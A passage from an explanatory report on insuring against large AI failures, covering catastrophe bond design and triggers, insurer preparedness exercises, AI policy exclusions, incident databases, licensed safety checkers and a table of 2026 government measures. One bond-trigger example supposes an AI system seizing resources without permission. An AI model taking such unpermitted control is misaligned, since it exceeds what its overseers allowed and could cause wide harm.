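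Catastrophe bonds pay a high coupon partly because investors must put up the full possible payout in advance, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to support many unrelated policies. Trout and colleagues say these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. AI bonds would also be unattractive because a disaster large enough to trigger them would probably hit AI shares too. Investors could hedge by betting against technology shares, but that would cost money.

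The bond also needs a trigger that nobody can easily dispute. Reti and Weil consider:

- **Court awards.** The bond would pay when courts had awarded a set amount in damages. This is accurate, but victims might wait years.
- **A measurable event.** One example is an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission. Payment would be fast, but the event might happen without much harm, or the harm without the event.
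- **Losses across the industry.** The bond would pay when AI-related losses passed a set total. Nobody would need to prove which company was at fault, but a careless developer would share the cost of its mistakes with the others.

Reti and Weil suggest a two-step trigger in which a technical failure would move the bond money into a holding account and a court ruling would release it. They also want the coupon to rise or fall with an independent safety score, so that safer developers pay less. They argue that if investors refused to buy the bonds, it would suggest that AI was riskier than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they did not trust the trigger or knew much less than the developer. Trout and colleagues conclude that the bonds cannot replace proper standards and audits.

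### Preparing before the event

Insurers are more likely to withdraw after a disaster they had never considered. Trout's case studies suggest that they price recognised risks fairly well, even uncertain ones such as reactor accidents, but were unprepared for terrorism in 2001 and business closures during the pandemic.

The US Treasury's yearly terrorism exercise helps with this problem. It began in 2016 and has been compulsory since 2017 for insurers with more than $10 million of relevant premiums. Each insurer estimates its own share of the losses and the government's. The 2026 version combines the attack on Virginia data centres with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider, whose service returns within a week. Carpenter and colleagues say the whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, and they want a similar exercise for AI.

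An AI disaster could be global and set off others, which would make it harder to describe than a bomb. Insurers would also struggle to add up their possible losses, because they often don't know which AI models their customers use. The first totals would probably be poor, but insurers would have to start asking customers about the models they use.

Fear of a disaster can also lead insurers to withdraw cover before one happens. In the 1990s, stories about the "Y2K" computer bug led insurers to exclude losses from it and to press customers to repair their software. An early exclusion for AI would still be better than a sudden one after a disaster, because customers could look for a specialist insurer before thousands of other firms were doing the same. CSIS and Trout and colleagues both want regulators to set a deadline for insurers to state whether each policy covers AI, as Lloyd's did for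 cyber losses. Without such a statement, a customer may not find out whether it is covered until there is a lawsuit. CSIS gives the example of Meta, which faces thousands of claims over social media addiction. In February 2026, a Delaware court decided that over 20 insurers did not have to defend the company against them.

Better records would help insurers judge whether an AI incident was a one-off or part of a pattern. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses to a NASA system in return for anonymity and some protection from penalties. They file tens of thousands of reports a year. CSIS wants NIST, the US standards agency, to run a similar database for AI. It also wants a law requiring reports of severe AI incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Such records would help insurers estimate the odds of common failures, such as chatbots inventing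 refund policies, much sooner than the odds of a $10 billion failure.

### What governments had done by December 2026

Several American proposals would license private organisations to check AI systems against safety standards. Insurers could then keep covering customers that passed while excluding others. Weil has warned that developers who choose and pay their own checkers will look for lenient ones, as bond issuers did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that these organisations would need a public licence and that the Connecticut and Ohio bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The CSIS study received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea.

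| Place | Measure | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Extending the terrorism backstop to 2034 | Both houses have passed versions; further House vote due in the week of 7 December |
| United States | Great American AI Act, with licensed checkers and incident reporting | Discussion draft released in June 2026 |
| Connecticut | Up to five licensed checkers, whose findings would count as evidence in lawsuits | Law signed in June 2026; trial starts in July 2027 |
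| Ohio | Licensed checkers, with strong protection from lawsuits for systems that pass | In committee in August 2026 |
| Illinois | Advanced AI developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Law signed in July 2026 |
| Britain | Modelling of AI disasters in financial services | Parliamentary committee's recommendation, January 2026 |
| European Union | Delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | In force since July 2026; first of these rules due in December 2027 |
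| China | Guidelines on insurance for AI and other priority technologies | Four government bodies issued them in March 2026; three regions chosen for trials |

None of the American, British or European measures would create a backstop for AI failures. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, so the EU has no common rules specifically for AI claims.

China has gone furthest in using the state to expand cover. Its guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves to support specialised insurance, and a state-controlled insurer already sells cover for copyright and reputational claims over AI-generated content. Because the state controls the largest insurers, it could also press them to keep selling cover after a disaster. Premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, but this growth came before the guidelines, so it is not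 evidence that they work.
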